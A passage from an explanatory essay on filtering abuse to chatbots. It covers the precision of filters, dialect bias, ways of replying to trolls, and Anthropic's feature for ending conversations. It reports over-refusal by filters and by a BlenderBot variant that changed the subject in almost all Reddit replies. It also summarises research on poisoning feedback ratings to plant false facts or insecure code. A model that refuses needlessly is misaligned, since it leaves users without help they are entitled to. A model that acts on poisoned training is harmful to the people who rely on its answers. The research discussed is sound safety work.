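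User-level detection could not have prevented this. The people who liked the flattery were giving their honest opinion, and they agreed with one another, so cross-validation would have marked them as trustworthy.

### Whether poisoned ratings are still a threat

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which feedback that an ordinary user could have given taught a model false facts and unsafe programming habits, which then appeared in its answers to other people. The model's scores on general tests hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the change. These results challenge two reasons developers had for thinking that malicious ratings would do little harm. They could expect millions of honest users to outweigh a few trolls, and ratings seemed to affect a model's tone more than its knowledge.

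The experiments used models with seven billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones, and poisoned examples made up 10% of the feedback. No single user could supply that share of ChatGPT's ratings. But Hillel and colleagues cite a finding that the success of poisoning depends more on the number of bad examples than on their share of the data. If that holds for ratings, a few hundred might be enough even in a very large collection, and having more honest users would protect the model less than it seems.

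Other experiments give mixed results. *SAFER* (2025) reports that reversing between 0.5% and 5% of preference labels could damage a reward model's judgement of safety without damaging its judgement of ordinary chat. But the researchers chose which labels to reverse by analysing the model's inner workings, which a troll on a public website can't do. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained on data that was 10% poisoned learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned examples, but this preference carried over only partly to new questions.

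These are all laboratory results, and a company that checks its data and tests each model before release has defences that the experiments left out. Poisoned feedback is still a practical concern, mainly because the attacker needs no special access and the damage can be hard to see. Attackers' aims have also changed since Tay. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend insecure code or repeat a false story about a company has more to gain than someone who wants it to swear, and a filter against offensive language would not catch the attacker's ratings or the chatbot's resulting answers.

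## What filtering costs ordinary users, and how a provoked chatbot should reply

Users never find out when a developer mistakenly discards their honest ratings. They are more likely to notice a false alarm during a conversation, because the chatbot apologises for no apparent reason, changes the subject or stops talking. These false alarms mostly affect people who were not trying to provoke the chatbot.

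### When most flags are wrong

Take 10,000 messages and a filter that catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Raters judged about 13% of users' messages to BlenderBot 3 rude or inappropriate, but a service that people use for work might receive 1% or less. The results for three levels of hostility are:

| Hostile messages | Hostile messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
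|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (1,300) | 1,170 | 435 | 73% |
| 1% (100) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% (10) | 9 | 500 | 2% |

If p is the share of messages that are hostile, r the recall and f the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, then:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The filter is equally good in all three cases, and the number of harmless messages it flags hardly changes, but it provides less benefit as hostile messages become rarer. An operator who installs a filter because of what happened to Tay, and then turns out to have civil users, gets much less protection for about the same number of false alarms. To make 73% of flags correct when 1% of messages are hostile, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.34% without losing any recall.

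A 5% false-alarm rate is also worse for regular users than it sounds. If false alarms were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless messages would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of setting off at least one. In practice, they cluster by topic. A person who spends an hour asking about medication may set off the filter repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday may never do so.

A filter with low precision can still be worth keeping. For a bot that posts in public, one hateful reply may do more damage than hundreds of unnecessary changes of subject. But low precision limits what the system can reasonably do to the people it flags, since most of them may be innocent.

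### What attack training did to precision

Training on attacks made the 2019 classifier flag more ordinary writing. Dinan and colleagues tested each version on the same Wikipedia comments:

| Training data besides Wikipedia comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Attacks from round 1 | 78.6% | 84.3% |
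| Attacks from rounds 1 and 2 | 73.3% | 85.4% |
| Attacks from rounds 1 to 3 | 71.4% | 86.1% |

For every 100 offensive comments, the original classifier caught about 82 and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. The final version caught 86 and wrongly flagged 35. It caught four or five more offensive comments but raised about 20 more false alarms. The version trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages raised only 18 false alarms, so the extra data alone can't explain the increase.

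The final version also flagged more harmless messages than the other two in friendly conversations, which are more like chats with a bot than Wikipedia editors' arguments are. One test set contained 900 harmless messages from conversations in which strangers got to know each other, and two workers had checked each one. The published scores imply that the final version flagged 34 of them, compared with 16 for the original and 11 for the version trained on ordinary offensive messages.

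The attacks probably caused much of this. They contained so little profanity that a classifier trained to catch them has to treat ordinary words as signs of offence. The researchers also set the threshold to get the best F1 on attacks. A developer could raise it for everyday use but would lose some protection, though Dinan and colleagues don't report how much.

A better classifier can make up for the loss. Xu and colleagues trained an improved one on the same messages in 2020, and it had an F1 of 85.0% on the Wikipedia comments, compared with 78.0% for the final 2019 version and 83.4% for the original. They think its initial training on Reddit conversations helped. They didn't train a version of it without the attacks, so attack training may still have lowered its score.

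### Whether users mind

Xu and colleagues also tested whether filters made BlenderBot less appealing to talk to. They had people chat normally with each version. Other workers then compared pairs of conversations, one with plain BlenderBot and one with a modified version, and chose which bot they would rather talk to at length. Separately, the researchers counted how often each version changed the subject in these friendly chats.

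| Version of BlenderBot | Workers who preferred it to plain BlenderBot | Replies that changed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on the 2019 attacks | 45% | 2.6% |
| Filter also trained on provoked conversations | 47% | 0.3% |
| Filter for sensitive topics | 37% | 8.0% |
| Topic filter and filter trained on the 2019 attacks | 50% | 8.0% |
| Trained from the beginning to change the subject | 45% | 0.0% |

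Only the topic filter's loss was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues recommend the filter trained on provoked conversations because it gave strong protection without making the bot noticeably less engaging.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the filter stepped in only once every 330 replies. It would have left most short conversations untouched, so the workers were mostly comparing BlenderBot with itself. The test shows that civil people talking about their hobbies rarely set off the filter. It doesn't show how they would have felt if they had, or what the filter is like for people who want to discuss religion or drugs. The topic filter's result is also hard to interpret. Adding a safety classifier to it brought the preference back to 50%, although the bot changed the subject just as often. Xu and colleagues couldn't explain this, and chance may have played a part.

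The bot trained from the beginning to change the subject did so in 97% of its replies to Reddit conversations, but never in friendly chats. Most of those changes were presumably unnecessary, since a classifier flagged only about one in six human replies in the Reddit conversations. A developer who tested the bot only on friendly volunteers would have seen no sign of excessive caution.

Developers can adjust this kind of caution. When Xu and colleagues built the change of subject into an existing BlenderBot, they tried giving the safety examples different weights. The results on Reddit conversations were:

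| Weight on the safety examples | Replies that changed the subject | Replies that a classifier flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 66.1% | 0.9% |

Plain BlenderBot had 10.0% of its replies flagged. The lightest training removed a quarter of the flagged replies with almost no downside, whereas raising the weight from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the flag rate by another 1.2 percentage points and made the bot avoid the conversation in an extra 17% of its replies. Xu and colleagues used the heaviest weight in their later tests, which suits a safety study better than a product.

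Developers now call unnecessary caution over-refusal, and Anthropic's weapons filters suggest that they can reduce it a great deal. A prototype refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, but in a later trial the filters refused only about one request in 2,000. At that rate, someone who made 20 harmless requests would have at most about a 1% chance of being refused. But questions about making nerve agents are rare and fairly easy to distinguish from others. Offensiveness has no such clear boundary, so a filter against it will probably struggle to reach the same rate.

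Any filter will block some legitimate users. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, being blocked doesn't by itself count as breaking a rule, and security and life-science specialists can apply for adjusted safeguards. Applying is a sensible remedy for professionals who run into the same block every day, but it doesn't help someone who asks one awkward question and gives up.

### Whose messages a filter flags

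False alarms also affect some groups more than others. A 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, showed that features of African American English correlate with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. A classifier trained to reproduce those labels will use any pattern that predicts them, including dialect, so it may flag a friendly remark written in African American English.

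An average can hide this. Suppose one user in ten writes in a dialect that the filter handles badly, so that it flags 14% of their harmless messages and 4% of everyone else's. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, as in the example above. If 1% of each group's messages are hostile, about 19% of the flags on the majority's messages are correct, compared with 6% of those on the minority's. A developer would notice the difference only by measuring the groups separately.

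The usual reply is that better data will reduce this bias. Sap and colleagues proposed telling the people who label messages the author's likely dialect or race, which addresses the bias at its source. Collecting more messages without changing how people label them would only reproduce the bias on a larger scale. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues worked on balancing datasets, which helps when a harmless word appears mostly in abusive examples. In 2020, Xia and colleagues instead changed the training to discourage the classifier from relying on dialect.

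These remedies make sense, but a good overall F1 score can't show that they have worked. Developers need test messages written by speakers of the dialect and labeled by people who understand it. Attack training doesn't supply these, because attackers write messages they intend to be offensive, while the missing examples are harmless messages that the classifier flags as offensive.

Switching off the filter might not help the same users, because chatbots have the bias too. Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that dialogue systems gave more offensive replies when the input was in African American English. Speakers of the dialect may therefore face more false alarms and also have more need of a filter on the bot's replies. It may be fairest to rely less on checking these users' messages and more on checking the bot's replies, though a biased classifier could misjudge the replies too.

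Correcting a bias needn't make a chatbot dull. Xu and colleagues trained a version of BlenderBot to use few gendered words, and workers preferred it to the plain version exactly half the time. The share of its replies to Reddit conversations that a classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 5.3%, though some of that fall may be because the classifier associated gendered words with abuse. Under provocation the change made almost no difference, with 55.6% of the new version's replies acceptable, compared with 55.0% of the plain version's.

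### What to say to an abusive user

Once a filter has flagged a message, the system still has to reply. Xu and colleagues tried two replies. In one, the bot apologized, saying it didn't know what to say and thanking the user for sharing. In the other, it changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics chosen at random. When they trained BlenderBot to apologize, only 40% of workers preferred it to the plain bot, a statistically significant loss. When they trained it to change the subject, 46% preferred it, and that shortfall could have been chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that a new topic at least gives people something to talk about.

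The result can look absurd, as when one version of the bot responded to a user's remark that women belong in the home by proposing to talk about Piccadilly Circus. The apology has a worse fault, since it thanks people for sharing their abuse. But these preferences come from ordinary conversations, so they don't show which reply better stops a troll.

Other researchers have compared replies to abuse directly. In 2019 Cercas Curry and Rieser studied replies to sexual harassment. Chin and colleagues (2020) compared styles of reply to abusive messages in general. Paranjape and colleagues (2020) had a chatbot in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams' bots talk to users of Amazon's voice assistant, and could observe what people did next. Xu and colleagues summarise the findings as follows:

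| Study | Replies compared | What the researchers measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cercas Curry and Rieser | Joking refusal, polite refusal, avoidance, non-committal answers, playing along | How appropriate people thought each reply was | The best reply depended on the type of offence |
| Chin and colleagues | Avoidance, empathy, counter-attack | How enjoyable people found the bot, and how negatively they responded | Empathy did best |
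| Paranjape and colleagues | Avoidance with the user's name, asking why, confronting and then changing the subject, empathy | Whether the user was offensive again | Avoidance with the user's name did best |

Empathy did best in one study but did worse than avoidance in another. These findings are compatible, because people may enjoy a sympathetic bot and still abuse it. "Empathy" also covers different kinds of reply. In Chin and colleagues' example of an empathetic reply, the bot apologises for disappointing the user and admits that it has a lot to learn. That would suit someone whose question the bot has just got wrong, but a troll could take it as an invitation to continue. Xu and colleagues warn that such differences in wording make it hard to compare the studies.

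For an operator worried about trolls, the most useful measure is how often users offend again, and by that measure the best reply briefly changes the subject and addresses the person by name. Perhaps the name reminds people that they are not anonymous. But the finding comes from a voice assistant in people's homes, and might not apply to a website where the user typed in a false name.

There is little reason for a chatbot to confront the user. Xu and colleagues give an example of a counter-attack in which the bot asks whether the user forgot to take their medication. A filter on replies ought to block that remark, and a troll would be glad to have a screenshot of it. A forceful reply is also the worst one to give by mistake. In the example with 1% hostile messages, the filter flags 585 messages, of which 495 are harmless. A counter-attack would insult the users who sent those harmless messages,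 while a change of subject would just puzzle them.

More than half the hostile messages in Searchable's data followed a failure by the chatbot. When a customer swears about a missing parcel, the bot should ignore the swearing and try to fix the problem rather than change the subject. To do this, it has to distinguish anger from provocation, which a classifier with only two labels can't do. Xu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that models should learn several kinds of reply and choose between them according to the offence. That was ambitious for a chatbot of the time, but it suits a current language model much better, because the model can read the whole conversation and write a reply to fit.

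### Talking to people about their own abuse

A patient chatbot might change how abusive people behave. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Reddit in *Taming toxic talk*, with help from moderators of seven large communities. The researchers invited people whose comments had been removed by moderators or automatic tools and had also received a high toxicity score from Google's Perspective. Requiring both reduced the risk of inviting someone because of a false alarm. Of about 7,400 people invited, 893 agreed to take part without payment.

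The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a control group, who had no conversation, or to one of several chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In the first wave, in 2023, the bots asked about the removed comment and why the person had written it. One told stories to make its point, and another appealed to the community's rules. Many participants became defensive or found the bots condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the bots more casual and had them begin with a broader question, either about what makes an online conversation productive or about something the person had done online and wasn't proud of.

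| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| People invited who took part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Foote and colleagues attribute these improvements to the gentler approach. It may explain only part of them, because they didn't assign people to the waves at random. The second invitation also drew fewer people, and those who agree to a general chat about online behaviour may be better disposed than those who want to argue about a deleted comment.

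The conversations didn't measurably change what people did afterwards. In the four weeks after their comments were removed, participants didn't differ significantly from the control group in average toxicity, share of toxic comments or further removals by moderators. Suspensions, which the researchers checked in the second wave, didn't differ significantly either. Even people who had reflected on their behaviour didn't improve more than the others.

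The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, so they were unlikely to change anyone's behavior. Foote and colleagues think the people who had good conversations may rarely have been toxic before the study, which would leave little room for visible improvement. Participants who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the bot. Others may have meant what they said and then lost their temper again, as the 2017 experiment with the frustrating quiz would suggest.

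The participants had abused other people, and most weren't trying to provoke a chatbot. Some did try to troll the bots or get round their instructions, but the bots stayed calm, and these users soon got bored and gave up. This supports the advice to give trolls as little reaction as possible, though Foote and colleagues didn't test calm bots against irritable ones. So a reply can end a provocation without changing the user, which is all an operator needs it to do.

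### Ending the conversation

A chatbot can also stop replying. Microsoft's Zo did this when users persisted with forbidden subjects, and Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability in August 2025. Anthropic's reason differed from Microsoft's. The company wanted to protect the model rather than the user, according to *Anthropic says some Claude models can now end 'harmful or abusive' conversations* (Ha, 2025). It said it was "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status, and it didn't claim that Claude was sentient or that abuse could hurt it. It presented the feature as part of its exploratory work on "model welfare".

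Claude is supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after it has refused several times and tried to redirect the user. It also won't end one if someone seems at risk of harming themselves or others, according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). That exception matters because a person in crisis may be abusive, and a filter that measured only abuse would cut them off.

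In October 2026, Anthropic announced a rule against cruelty to Claude that goes with this feature. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company said the rule covers only extreme cases in which people are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research on models.

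The clause gives no reason. It appears in a list of rules against cruel and harmful conduct, most of which protect people from harms such as bullying and self-harm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects it with the company's continuing work on whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. Protecting the public doesn't seem to be the aim, and the rule would be an odd way to do it, since a troll who wants a shocking screenshot has a discernible purpose. Another clause of the same policy fits provocation much better, because it forbids users to bypass the product's safeguards without permission, for example by getting the model to produce harmful output.

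Prada (2026), in *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, objects that technology companies are protecting a program while letting people suffer harassment and death threats on their platforms. This complaint is fair to social networks but less fair to Anthropic, whose policy also forbids using Claude to bully or harass people. A rule protecting the model doesn't take protection away from anyone, though it would do some harm if the company enforced it carelessly against people who were merely angry.

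How Anthropic enforces the rule therefore matters to ordinary users. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, describes ending the conversation as the main measure and notes that the company doesn't explicitly mention bans for this offence. But the policy lets Anthropic warn, limit, suspend or remove anyone who breaks its rules. Goa writes that the company has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether this happens only in extreme cases.

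Waiting for repeated abuse is sound in principle. Suppose 1% of users send only hostile messages, and a system with the filter from the first example acts only after three flags in a row. Over any three messages, it would act against 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the hostile users. If false alarms were independent, it would act against only 0.05³ ≈ 0.01% of the others. About 98% of its actions would then be against hostile users, compared with 15% if it acted on a single flag.

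False alarms are least independent for the users a filter wrongly flags most often. If someone's dialect or medical condition makes the filter flag half their harmless messages, the chance of three flags in a row is 12.5%. Counting flags therefore protects most users very well but this group much less. Before it ends a conversation or restricts an account, the system should at least consider what the user was trying to do, as Anthropic's exemptions require.

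Mistaken account bans are the most harmful errors, and some figures on them are public. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Those bans covered violations of all kinds and predate the rule on cruelty. Users appealed 398,000 times, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably between the two, because some wrongly banned people must have given up without appealing, while those who did appeal presumably had better cases than most.
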